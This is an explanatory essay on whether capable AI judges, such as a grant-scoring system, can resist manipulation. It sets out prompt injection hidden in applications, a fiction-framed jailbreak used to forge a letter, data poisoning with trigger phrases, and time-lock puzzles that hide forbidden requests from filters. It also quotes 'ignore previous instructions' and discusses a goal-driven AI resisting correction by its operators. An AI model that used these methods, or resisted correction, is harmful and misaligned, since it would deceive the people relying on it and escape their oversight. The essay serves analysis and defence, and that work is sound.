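# Can AI Become Too Capable to Be Manipulated? The Claim, the Vulnerable Period Before It, and Trust in Judges

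## What it means to mislead an AI

Manipulating an AI system means getting it to act wrongly through what it reads or the data it learned from, without breaking into the computer that runs it. A bad actor is a person, group or state that tries to do this for ends the system's rightful users or operators would reject. Manipulation matters most when the AI works as a judge, meaning that other people accept its verdict, whether in a court or in distributing public money. Some technology optimists expect the problem to fade as AI improves, because a capable enough system would recognize lies and tricks. Critics answer that a system can do a task well and still be easy to fool, and that people will rely on AI judges before anyone has made them hard to fool.

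Suppose a research funder lets an AI award its grants. The AI reads each application, looks up some related work and scores the application out of ten, and the highest-scoring applications get funded. One applicant has a weak project and wants a grant anyway.

Some research funders already use AI in a similar way to this example. Applications to twelve funders rose by an average of 57% between 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and 2025, according to an analysis covered in Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026), and some funders have turned to AI to help with the load. Carbonell Cortés and López-Verdeguer describe a pilot at the "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain in which an algorithm picks out immature proposals and suggests their removal to a human overseer. Science|Business reported that it screened out about one in six applications to one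 biomedical call, with two people checking the rejections. CRANE, a British cybersecurity research network, went further and used AI to reject half of the proposals in a funding call before any person had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Academics protested, and ten days later Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that the network had promised to look at all the applications again. The call was probably the one set out in CRANE's *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems*, which offered about £580,000 and listed "AI integrity" among its themes.

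### Four routes to a wrong verdict

The applicant can lie, describing a pilot study that never took place, with a believable table of results and a letter of support that the partner never wrote. The judge may then reason correctly from false premises and fund a worthless project. A more capable judge will catch more of the lies that can be detected from the application itself, such as a percentage that no whole number of patients could produce or a triumphant conclusion drawn from weak data. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists such conclusions among the ways to fool an AI that referees scientific papers.

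A consistent lie leaves no such trace, so to catch it the judge needs knowledge of the world, such as whether the ethics committee ever met or whether there are samples in the freezer. A system could look up some of this, but somebody has to go and ask about anything that nobody has written down. UKRI, the public research funder that supports CRANE, plans interviews for higher-risk awards as part of its changes to grant assessment. An applicant can also plant false evidence outside the application for the judge to find if it looks up related work. Wang and colleagues class this as a kind of poisoning, but it doesn't change the model and works like any other false testimony.

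Instead of lying, the applicant can hide a sentence in the file, where a human reader would not notice it, that tells the AI to recommend the project. If the AI follows that sentence as though the funder had written it, the applicant has carried out a prompt injection. Authors have already tried this on AI referees. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) counted 18 such manuscripts on a preprint server, and Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reported similar prompts in published papers.

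*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the clearest account of why a machine would obey the wrong person. Its example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs, but the same explanation applies to the grant office. The developer writes an instruction to score the application against the funder's criteria, and the software pastes the applicant's text after it. The language model receives both as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the token most likely to come next. Nothing inside the model marks one part of that sequence as an order and another as material to examine.

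Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, text that a stranger types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers learned to prevent this with parameterised queries, which define the command in advance so that the database never treats the stranger's text as part of it. Language models have no equivalent way to guarantee this separation. Developers can lower the risk by training a model to give priority to the operator's instructions or by marking the applicant's text as data. But David C calls these models "inherently confusable" and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix the weakness.

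Telephone networks once had a similar weakness. In the 1960s, people could make free calls from American pay phones by playing a 2,600 Hz tone, which a toy whistle from a cereal box happened to produce. This worked because the switches received commands over the same line that carried voices. AT&T changed the tones and tried to keep them secret, but callers found new tricks. The problem ended only after a redesign in the 1980s moved the commands to a separate channel. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, argues that today's language models cannot be fixed this way because much of their usefulness comes from letting data change what they do, though he expects that a researcher will eventually find a way to separate data from commands.

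To resist injection, then, the grant judge needs a firm line between data and commands. Until someone can draw that line inside the model, David C advises developers to use ordinary software to limit what the system can do, so that a confused model can do little damage. This is good advice for an assistant that handles email, but it helps a judge much less. The funder can stop its AI from sending messages or moving money, but the damage from a judge is a wrong score, and the funder can't stop the application from influencing the score because the system exists to score applications on what they say.

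The applicant can persuade an AI without lying or hiding instructions, by rewriting the summary until it sounds important or by answering each criticism with the assurance that any expert would see the point. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, found that rewording a paper's abstract raised AI reviewers' scores while the science stayed the same. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, confident rebuttals with no new evidence also raised scores, and cautious phrasing in the paper lowered them.

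The defence here is stable judgment. A project should get the same score however its author describes it and however hard its author pushes. But a judge should still change its score in response to a good rebuttal, since reviewers make mistakes. The line between manipulation and honest work is also unclear. Grant writing has always involved persuasion, and Gal notes that the reworded abstracts are hard to tell from ordinary scientific editing. Probably the best one can do is ask whether the score changed for a reason the funder would accept on reflection.

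A bad actor can mislead an AI judge by corrupting its training data long before the call for proposals opens. Models learn from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the open web, and a bad actor can add to that text. Enough planted documents could teach the future judge to associate a certain phrase or research group with excellence, so that it gives a higher score to an application containing that phrase. The application itself may be truthful, modest in tone and free of commands, so a careful reading would not reveal the manipulation. The judge therefore needs clean training data, and somebody has to know where the documents came from and who could have altered them.

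Poisoning training data is the most speculative route for a grant applicant. Wang and colleagues know of no confirmed attack of this kind on collections of academic papers. They also cite research in which a small and nearly constant number of poisoned documents was enough to compromise models of varying sizes, so a larger model is not automatically safer. A researcher seeking one grant is unlikely to bother, but a state that wanted to bias many AI judges for years might.

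### Jailbreaks and injections

Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, argues that prompt injection and jailbreaking "are not the same thing" (Willison, 2024), though people often confuse them. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do something its developer trained or filtered it not to do.

The dishonest applicant might use both methods. He first asks a commercial chatbot to forge the letter from the ethics committee. When it refuses, he disguises the request as a scene for a novel, and it writes the letter. This is a jailbreak, and the applicant is both the user and the bad actor. He then submits his application with a hidden instruction in it, and a programme officer at the funder runs the AI judge on the file. In this case, the user is the officer, who is the victim.

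Jailbreaks and injections call for different defences. The model has to refuse its own user to stop a jailbreak, and the developer can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. An injection requires the model to keep serving its user while a stranger interferes, and that stranger may have no account to close. The damage also differs, because a jailbreaker gets whatever the model can produce, while an injector gets the use of whatever the victim has entrusted to the model, which at the grant office is the budget. A system's record against one attack is therefore poor evidence of how well it resists the other.

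Some cases are hard to classify as either prompt injection or jailbreaking. Willison's test for injection, as quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, is whether an application joins trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from someone else. Schneier mentions a customer who talked a car dealer's chatbot into selling a car for a dollar. By Willison's test, this was an injection against the dealer, even though the customer was the chatbot's user. The grant applicant's case is of a narrower kind that security specialists call indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no direct access to the system and only writes something that it will later read.

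### Average case and worst case

One way to test the grant judge is to run it on old applications and compare its scores with those of experts. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) did this with 2,267 British applications and six fairly small open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The best of them, Google's Gemma 3 27B, agreed with individual reviewers almost as well as the reviewers agreed with each other. The average rank correlation, where 1 means an identical ordering and 0 means no relation, was 0.19 for the model and 0.24 among the reviewers. The model agreed much less with members of the funding panels, at 0.14, compared with 0.38 among the panellists themselves. UKRI plans a similar retrospective trial, which will compare what AI would have concluded about past applications with the decisions that people made.

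Tests like these measure capability, which is how well a system does on ordinary tasks when nobody is trying to make it fail. The old applications were written for human readers, so their writers had little reason to look for a machine's weak points. Robustness is how well a system does when someone is looking for those weak points. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025) defines robust systems as ones that behave safely even on inputs designed to trick them, and warns that perfect robustness is out of reach and may be impossible.

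Let D be the stream of ordinary applications and err(x) the chance that the judge gets application x wrong. Capability depends on the average of err(x) over D. To define robustness, let A(x) be the set of all files an applicant with project x could submit, including the honest one. Robustness depends on the largest value of err that the applicant can find in A(x). This value is never smaller than the error on the honest file, and it can be far larger. Suppose one odd sentence makes the judge fund anything, and the sentence appears in none of 10,000 past applications. The judge could match the experts on all 10,000, and anyone who discovered the sentence could still get any project funded.

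The average and the worst case also have to be measured differently. A random sample gives a fair estimate of the average, but the worst case has to be searched for. A failed search does not prove that no successful attack exists, because the searcher may have lacked the time or knowledge to find it. An adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and changes the attack to suit it, may later succeed.

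Repetition makes matters worse. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that work, and the figure means little without the number of attempts allowed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a grant judge resists 99.9% of attacks, so that p = 0.1%. A single try will almost certainly fail, but the applicant's chance of at least one success is about 9.5% over a hundred tries, 63% over a thousand, and 95% over three thousand. To keep that chance below 1% over a thousand tries, the funder would need to reduce p to roughly 0.001%, a hundredfold improvement.

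The assumption that attempts are independent is questionable. If the judge always gives the same answer to the same file, sending that file a thousand times amounts to one try, and the formula overstates the danger. An attacker who learns from each failure raises p with later attempts, so the formula understates the danger. Funders can also limit k. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, describes a British funding call that allowed each research organisation to lead only one application. But such a cap limits only the applications submitted to the funder. If the judge runs on an open-weight model, or on something close to one, the applicant can rehearse on a private copy and submit only the version that worked. AI Frontiers likewise describes open models in general as testing grounds for attacks on better-protected systems.

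The harm done by a single successful deception also matters. If a thousand cheats each try once, the invented judge will on average fund one of them. A funder might accept that, since its human panels have surely done worse. The same rate would be too high for a system that controls something where one failure is a catastrophe.

More capability might well lower p, but there is no obvious reason it would do so equally on every route. Knowledge and judgment seem likely to improve as AI improves. Separating data from commands seems to depend more on design, and a clean training history depends on the people who collected the data. This leaves two questions about the grant judge and any AI in its position. The first is whether enough capability ends manipulation by every route, even when people keep searching for one that works. The second is what happens before it does, in the vulnerable period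 when people already rely on AI for important decisions and bad actors can still manipulate it.

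## The argument that enough capability defeats manipulation, and the main replies

The argument that a capable enough AI will outgrow manipulation has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Manipulation works only through error or ignorance. The victim either reasons badly or lacks some fact.
2. Capability removes error and ignorance.
3. So enough capability removes manipulation.

The grant office example shows the argument's appeal. The invented pilot study works because the judge does not know that no pilot took place, and the hidden sentence works because the judge mistakes the applicant's words for the funder's. A judge that knew more and reasoned better would surely fall for fewer such tricks. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to find fault with one of them. But the second premise has to hold in full. If capability only makes mistakes rarer, manipulation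 only becomes rarer too, and an attacker who can keep trying needs just one of the mistakes that remain.

### Who makes the argument

Hardly anyone prominent defends the argument in this form. The bluntest statement of it is *The weakest model in the selector*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a writer whose main worry is that superintelligent AI will wipe out humanity. The post predicts that jailbreaks will end once an AI is intelligent enough and understands clearly enough what it wants. A human would then find it "functionally impossible" to turn the AI to their own ends. The prediction doesn't cover attacks by other AIs.

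A looser version of the claim is that robustness will arrive naturally as systems become more capable and general. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, says that safety researchers had often assumed this. It names none of them and argues against the assumption. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Smarter, Not Safer* (2025) likewise called it a popular claim that better capabilities would make models safer, while announcing a study that found evidence against it. People seem to take the strong form for granted more often than they argue for it.

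Seth Herd, who works on AI systems built around language models, made a hedged version of the argument in the discussion under his *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025). He thought there was a good chance that jailbreaking would stop mattering once AI became more coherent and better at examining itself, but that it might persist if a language model still produced the system's thoughts.

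Well-known technology optimists make similar claims, but theirs are weaker or different. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, comes closest on judges in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He hopes AI could make courts more impartial because it can make broad, fuzzy judgments in a repeatable way. He does not propose replacing judges with AI, and he allows that such ideas "may be unrealistically utopian." His concern is bias, though, and an unbiased judge can still be easy to fool. Repeatability may even help a cheat, since a trick that works on one copy of an AI judge will probably work on all of them. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei also calls the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable."

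The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen bases his optimism about AI on the value of intelligence. His June 2023 essay, which Alan Jacobs has annotated, starts from the claim that human intelligence improves a very broad range of life outcomes. That claim could support the argument that enough capability defeats manipulation, since avoiding swindlers is presumably one of those outcomes. But of the five common fears about AI that he discusses, Andreessen agrees with one, that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things (quoted on the blog Marginal Revolution in *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world*, 2023). His remedy is to use AI for defence and to build systems that verify people and content (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*). He would have less need of such systems if he expected AI to see through every fake.

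Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told TIME in January 2024 that the answer to AI in the wrong hands was "my good AI against your bad AI," with smarter, good systems taking down the bad ones as police and armies do. This forecast about who would win depends on the good side having the better AI, and it could fail if the bad side found a way to trick that AI without outmatching it.

### Whether manipulation always needs a mistake

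Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, imagine a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger and then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the money in the till. No worker would do it. A chatbot asked whether the worker should comply will also say no, yet the same model might comply if it were running the window. The model has the right rule, so a missing rule can't explain the failure. Schneier and Raghavan argue that the model fails because it can't tell whether it is really serving customers or only playing along with a hypothetical.

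A defender of the first premise can reply that the model is still ignorant of something, namely its own situation. That is fair, but if every successful manipulation counts as some sort of error, the first premise becomes true by definition. The second premise then has to be that capability will remove all of these failures, including ones that no test of facts or reasoning would reveal.

Some manipulation doesn't seem to involve a false belief. People sometimes carry out a superior's order while believing that it breaks the rules, because they give the superior's authority more weight than what they know. Training can produce something similar in a language model. Developers design models to please, as Schneier and Raghavan note, which makes a model more likely to comply with a request. A model judging grant applications could correctly label an applicant's rebuttal as empty and still raise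 the score, and teaching it more about science would not prevent this.

### Whether capability removes the mistakes

Critics of the second premise usually argue that resisting tricks is a skill of its own. Their longest-running evidence comes from programs that label photographs. Researchers showed in 2013 that they could make such a program mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Willison (2024) quotes Nicholas Carlini, a specialist in these attacks, as saying that over 9,000 papers in ten years had made very limited progress on "this one small problem." Carlini told the people working on language models that their problem was harder.

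Accuracy on ordinary photographs improved a great deal in those years. By early 2023, according to FAR.AI, the best program correctly labelled 91% of the images in a standard test called ImageNet. A leading defence mathematically guaranteed only 77.8% accuracy if an attacker made a minute change to each image, and 54.6% if the change was three times as large, though people still could not see it. An ordinary program from 2012 had scored 62% without being attacked. The defence also reduced accuracy on untouched images. It scored 84%, which unprotected programs had reached four years earlier. FAR.AI calls this loss a robustness tax, and suspects that it may make the most capable systems at any given time especially vulnerable.

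These figures are old and photographs are a narrow case. They show that a capable system can still be easy to attack, so capability and robustness are not the same thing, but they don't show that the gap must last. The same essay points out that capability often does help. For example, training image programs on more data before their main task makes them harder to attack. Much of the weakness of AI systems may also come from incompetence, which would disappear in a system that really understood its subject. FAR.AI found this plausible but was deeply unsure. In a later talk, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI asked whether the first models able to cause large-scale harm would still be vulnerable to simple tricks. He thought the answer was far from obvious, because more computing power and data had solved other problems that researchers had failed to solve for over a decade.

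Optimists can also refuse to extrapolate from language models. In the exchange with Herd, a commenter argued that the flaws of present models are a poor guide to an AI that could do research by itself, play against clever opponents and correct its own biases. This is probably the optimists' best argument, and nobody can fully test it before such a system exists. But it makes safety depend on the system finding and fixing each weakness before an attacker finds it, or at least before the attacker can do much with it.

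The LessWrong post *The weakest model in the selector* offers another reason for optimism in a reply to a commenter, who had objected that smart people are only partly harder to trick and that expecting the same of AI was anthropomorphism. According to the reply, being hijacked is bad for an AI whatever its goals, so an AI with strong goals will have reason to resist. But having a reason to resist doesn't make an AI able to do so. People lose their savings to fraud despite having every reason to keep them. Such an AI would also guard its goals against everyone, so it would have much the same reason to resist a funder who wanted to correct its judgment as an applicant who wanted to corrupt it.

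Attackers gain from the same progress. FAR.AI would be surprised if the AI systems of 2040 fell for attacks from 2020, but thinks they could well fall for attacks invented in between. At the grant office, the applicant can use a better model to forge his letter and write a more persuasive summary. If both sides improve at the same rate, the judge may be no safer than before. There are exceptions, such as noughts and crosses, which a program can play perfectly, so that no opponent can beat it, however capable. FAR.AI expects such guarantees to be much harder to get in open-ended settings, and judging research is about as open-ended as a task can be.

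Clever people also join cults, even though humans evolved among other humans who were trying to manipulate them. Some cult members have lost their possessions, their freedom and even their lives. FAR.AI concludes that human-level intelligence is not enough to make a system robust, though a level far above that might be. The comparison with humans may also understate the problem for machines. A swindler can't copy a victim and test ten thousand lies on the copies, and experiments on people are slow and expensive, so people may have weak points that nobody has found. Attackers could practise on a model, so a model with exactly the same judgment as a careful human reviewer could be easier to manipulate than the reviewer.

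### How people resist tricks

Schneier and Raghavan describe three layers of human defence. Instinct gives people a rough sense of what is normal and makes them careful about anything that could go badly wrong or can't be undone. Social life teaches them whom to trust, since they remember who has helped and who has cheated. Institutions add procedures, approvals and a manager to consult. Drawing on these layers, people judge a request by what they see and hear, who is asking, and what is appropriate to their role. If something feels off, they stop and reconsider, which Schneier and Raghavan call an interruption reflex.

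Successful con artists work around these defences by changing what the victim believes is happening. In the "big store" cons of the Depression, teams of swindlers set up fake businesses. Online fraudsters now spend a long time building trust before they ask for money. In the 1990s and 2000s, one man phoned fast-food restaurants, claimed to be a police officer, and during long calls got managers to strip-search their employees. The managers complied despite having training and a chain of command.

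A more capable model could plausibly supply some of this by itself. Recognizing what is normal depends largely on knowledge, so a better model should notice that an order for 18,000 cups of water, which reportedly crashed an AI system at Taco Bell, is abnormal. But a grant judge with no memory of past dealings cannot connect an applicant with last year's forged letter, however capable it is, unless the funder gives it the records. Greater capability also doesn't give the judge a boss to ask, so the funder has to employ one and decide when the judge must refer a case to them.

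Schneier and Raghavan divide the faults of language models in a similar way. They attribute overconfidence and eagerness to please to training choices, and the missing interruption reflex to poor engineering. Developers could presumably fix both without a scientific breakthrough. But the two think resistance to prompt injection needs fundamental advances, and they do not know whether anyone can build an immune language model while trusted commands and untrusted text share one channel. They wrote in January 2026 that models fall for flattery and false urgency that wouldn't fool a third-grader. That may not stay true for long, but making a model smarter does not remove the shared channel.

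They also suggest that an AI agent can probably be only two of three things: fast, smart and secure. For a drive-through, they would give up intelligence by training a model narrowly on food orders and having it pass everything else to a manager. This is an unproven rule of thumb, but it fits the grant office well. A judge of research can't be narrow, so the funder would have to give up speed and send doubtful cases to people. If many cases are doubtful, the funder loses most of the time it bought the AI to save.

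### Changing the design

Some people who doubt that scale will solve the problem think a different design might. LeCun told TIME that most human knowledge never appears in text, and that AI needs "world models," which a system would learn by watching how the world behaves. Schneier and Raghavan mention world models as a possible way for AI to lose its naivety. It would not come quickly. Brown University (2026) reported LeCun's view that, at the very best, people might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path towards human-level intelligence.

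Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who favours open and decentralized development, proposed something more immediate in June 2026, during the dispute over whether Anthropic could reopen access to its Fable model. In his proposal, *Un-Jailbreakable AI Models Aren’t a Thing*, a language model would write the answers and a different kind of program would decide whether to release them.

Suppose a user uploads software and asks for a security fix. The language model writes one, and the system quarantines the answer if it flags it as possibly risky. Several tools then formally describe what the answer does, what resources it uses and what they could not work out. Some of these tools are language models, some analyse the code without running it, and some run it in a sealed test environment. A logic engine combines their findings with evidence about the user, such as a verified identity or proof of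 control over the software. This evidence has to come from outside the prompt, because the prompt itself may be an attempt to manipulate the system. The system can then release part of the answer, such as the fix and a test for it, and withhold the working exploit that the fix implies.

Any one of these tools can flag a danger, but a tool's failure to find a problem doesn't clear the answer. Suppose five tools each miss a dangerous answer 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all five will miss it with probability 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. If they all miss the same answers, the figure stays at 10% no matter how many tools the developer adds. This is one of Goertzel's main reasons for wanting open development, since tools from many separate groups are less likely to fail together than tools from a single company. Adding tools also increases false alarms. If each tool wrongly flags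 5% of harmless answers, again independently, then 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, of harmless answers will get at least one flag.

Goertzel acknowledges that the checks give no complete guarantee and that the logical reasoning takes a lot of computation. Anyone can also download an open model and run it without the checks. He replies that a determined attacker would have got the capability anyway and that most people won't bother, but he does not think this reply works for engineered pathogens, where one success is enough and nobody can undo it. A commenter on his post recalled Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun*, in which robots kill someone by carrying out separate orders that each look harmless. Goertzel's system would check a user's earlier requests to catch this, though an attacker could presumably spread the requests over many accounts. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections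 Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports a mathematical argument that language models protected by filters can never be completely safe.

The proposal helps a judge less than it helps a chatbot. It is mainly a defence against jailbreaks, and Goertzel leaves prompt injection to other methods. It also works best on output that a tool can check independently. Running a program in a sealed environment shows what it does, but there is no such test for whether a research project deserves eight out of ten. A funder could still apply the idea to part of the work by having separate software check the citations, arithmetic and ethics approval against outside records. But some component would still have to read the applicant's prose and judge the project's quality, and the applicant could try to manipulate that component.

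Developers can also keep the same basic design and work directly on its weaknesses. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) makes the general point that "AI safety will not be solved on its own." AI Frontiers reports that the leading models have become much harder to break since the early jailbreaks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies credits dedicated engineering for the improvement, although his team still broke every frontier model it tested. The models also became more capable during this time, so we can't tell from their record alone how much of the improvement came from the engineering.

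### What each side predicts

Let p(c, a) be the chance that a single attempt succeeds when the defending system has capability c and the attacker has capability a. If the strong argument is right, p falls towards zero as c grows, however large a is, even without special work on robustness. Most critics would accept the weaker claim that p falls as c grows if a stays fixed, because old tricks tend to stop working on new models. A new model that resists last year's attacks is therefore weak evidence for either side. The two sides disagree about what happens when c and a rise together, so the useful experiments are those where attackers have up-to-date tools and can adapt.

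FAR.AI proposed comparing how fast capability and robustness improve as developers scale systems up. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power halves a system's ordinary errors, so three increases cut its error rate from 8% to 1%. Suppose also that a single attack attempt initially succeeds 80% of the time. If each increase also halves the attack success rate, three increases bring it to 10%, and robustness has kept pace with capability. If each increase cuts the rate by only a tenth, it ends at 58%, and the gap has widened. If each cuts it by three-quarters, it ends at about 1%, and the gap has nearly closed. Optimists should expect the last result. People who think resistance is a separate skill should expect attack success to fall slowly unless developers work on resistance directly.

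Those who put design first expect systems of similar capability to differ widely, depending on how each system separates commands from data and who checks its output. They also expect scaling up a bad design to stop lowering p while p is still well above zero. If Schneier and Raghavan are right about their three qualities, secure systems will be slow or narrow. If resistance comes from an AI's own goals, as the LessWrong author expects, the systems that are hardest for attackers to manipulate should also be hard for their rightful operators to correct.

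## What theory says about misleading an ideal judge

The argument that capability defeats manipulation assumes that manipulation works only through error or ignorance. To test what ignorance alone allows, economists have modeled a judge who makes no errors. This judge weighs all evidence exactly as probability theory requires and knows that the person supplying it wants a particular verdict. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a prosecutor can still get such a judge to convict twice as many people as are guilty.

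### The prosecutor's investigation

In their example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and both the judge and the prosecutor know this. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so she convicts if she thinks the chance of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants convictions whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the experts, but he must by law report the full result truthfully. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and why.

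If he investigates nothing, she acquits everyone, because 30% is below her threshold. If he finds out the whole truth every time, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. He does better with a test that is bad in a carefully chosen way. Suppose it always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also points to guilt with probability q when the defendant is innocent. After such a result, Bayes' rule gives the judge's belief as

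P(guilty | result points to guilt) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q).

This reaches 0.5 only if 0.7q is at most 0.3, so q can be at most 3/7, or about 43%. To get as many convictions as possible, the prosecutor sets q to 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, the test points to all 30 who are guilty and to 3/7 of the 70 who are innocent, which is another 30. The judge convicts all 60, knowing that only 30 of them are guilty.

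At exactly 50% the judge has no preference between the verdicts, and the model assumes that she convicts. The assumption matters little, because if the prosecutor lowers q to 42%, the judge's belief rises to 50.5% and she still convicts about 59 people.

The judge gets 70 of the 100 cases right, since she convicts the 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 innocent ones. She would also have got 70 right by acquitting everyone without hearing any evidence. The investigation didn't make her more accurate, and it gave the prosecutor 60 convictions instead of none. So whoever controls the evidence can steer a perfect reasoner, but he can't make her worse off on average by her own standard, because a judge who knows where the evidence came from could always ignore it. Her mistakes now send 30 innocent people to prison instead of letting 30 guilty people go free, and the defendants may not share her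 view that these are equally bad.

A grant applicant could do something similar by designing a pilot study that all good projects and 3/7 of bad ones pass. If 30% of projects are good, a funder that pays for any project with at least a 50% chance of being good would fund 60% of them. Making the funder's AI smarter would not change that number, which depends only on the 30% and the 50%. The only thing the AI doesn't know is whether this project is good, and the applicant's study design limits how much anyone can learn about that.

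Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, and the prosecutor in the example does this without lying. Lying would not help him against this judge. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication gains him more than honestly reporting the result of a well-chosen test, so 60% is the highest conviction rate he can expect as long as the judge knows how far to trust him. He can exceed that rate by deceiving her about how far to trust him. If she believes he is using the 3/7 test, but he has secretly rigged it to indicate guilt every time, she convicts all 100 defendants and is right about 30. She reasons as well as before, but she is much worse off than if she had heard nothing.

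The example also assumes that the prosecutor controls all the evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused, so an unexpected witness would spoil the prosecutor's plan. They think the model fits best where a study's design is public and its results are hard to suppress, as with registered drug trials.

### What protects the judge

One protection is a stricter standard. If the judge convicts only when her belief in guilt is at least t, the same algebra limits the prosecutor to a conviction rate of 0.3/t. At t = 90%, he gets about 33 convictions out of 100 and she is right about 97 cases, because he has to run a much better test to convince her. But she has to keep to the stricter standard. If a result leaves her belief at 60%, convicting is the better bet by her original standard, and a prosecutor who expects her to give in will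 design the test accordingly. A funder could bind itself with a published rule. An AI judge doesn't acquire such a rule by becoming more intelligent, although it might keep to one more reliably than a person would.

Scepticism about missing evidence also helps, provided nobody can forge the evidence. The argument goes back to *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), among other works. Suppose an independent laboratory gives every project a signed score from 1 to 10, with equal numbers of projects at each score, and applicants can withhold their score but can't alter it. If the funder assumed that silent applicants were average, at 5.5, everyone with a 6 or more would disclose. The remaining applicants would average 3, so those with a 4 or a 5 would disclose too. The average would then fall to 2, so the 3s would disclose, and then to 1.5, so the 2s would disclose. In the end, only applicants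 with a 1 have nothing to gain by disclosing, and the funder can safely treat silence as a 1.

Scepticism about silence works less well when the silence has an innocent explanation, such as a laboratory that never got round to testing the project. It also can't produce evidence that nobody gathered. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that their result stays the same if the prosecutor may hide what he finds, so long as the judge knows which investigation he ran and can verify whatever he reports. Because she is sceptical, he gains nothing by hiding results, but he still gets convictions 60% of the time because he chose an investigation that would never reveal the whole truth, even to him.

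A more capable AI should be good at this kind of scepticism. It could notice that an application describes three experiments but reports results for only two, or ask why the pilot had no control group. But however capable the AI is, making the evidence verifiable still requires signed results, public registries and laboratories that applicants can't bribe.

Courts also rely on rival parties. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies decision makers who depend on verifiable information from people with a stake in the outcome. Competition between the parties may be unnecessary if the decision maker thinks strategically and knows both what matters and what each party wants. Otherwise, competition is generally not enough, though it can make up for a judge's naivety when the parties' interests are opposed enough. A capable judge can therefore do without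 rival parties to some extent, but only if it also knows a good deal about the case and the people in it.

In the prosecutor's example, a defence lawyer who could order tests would undo the scheme. Half of the 60 defendants who face conviction are innocent. The lawyer wants acquittals, so she orders a conclusive test for all 60, and the judge acquits the 30 innocent defendants and gets every case right. But *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that the effect of competition on how much the parties reveal is ambiguous in general. Competition can't reduce the information below what the parties would reveal by colluding if, roughly, each party can add whatever evidence it likes to what the others have produced. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) shows that when every party has that freedom, more competition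 tends to bring out more information.

Nobody in a grant office has the job of arguing that a project is bad, but applicants do compete for the same money. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models this situation by letting each contestant decide how much to reveal about its own proposal. It proves that each one reveals more as the number of contestants grows, and that in the limit of infinitely many they reveal everything. Passing a fixed threshold is no longer enough when the funder can pick a rival whose quality is better established. People behaved somewhat like this in the laboratory study *Competition in Persuasion An Experiment* (2021), where adding a second sender increased the total information and the receiver's earnings, but the senders still did not reveal everything. These models leave out forged evidence, which competition might well encourage.

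Lastly, the judge can investigate for herself. Suppose that after the prosecutor has reported, she picks 12 of the 60 cases at random and learns the truth about each. On average, 6 of the 12 defendants are innocent, so she gets 76 cases right instead of 70. Greater capability can make such checks much less work when the evidence is in records an AI can read, but it doesn't give the AI legal power to demand evidence or physical access to it.

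Asking more people doesn't always help, either. In a model by Thordal-Le Quement, a decision maker pays to consult experts one at a time and can't tell which are biased. The biased experts imitate the unbiased ones so that she will stop asking. She can end up worse off when more experts are available or when consulting them gets cheaper.

### When the guard is weaker than the model

The ideal judge has unlimited time to think, but computation costs money in real systems, and developers often put a small, fast program in front of a large language model to block dangerous requests. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models no such filter can work.

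Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic device from the 1990s that hides a message until the reader has done a set amount of computing. The sender can make the puzzle quickly, but the reader can't shorten the work by spreading it over many machines. If the model can afford the work and the filter can't, an attacker can send a forbidden request that only the model is able to read. To the filter, a prompt with a hidden request looks the same as an innocent one, so that

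P(filter blocks a hidden request) ≈ P(filter blocks an innocent prompt).

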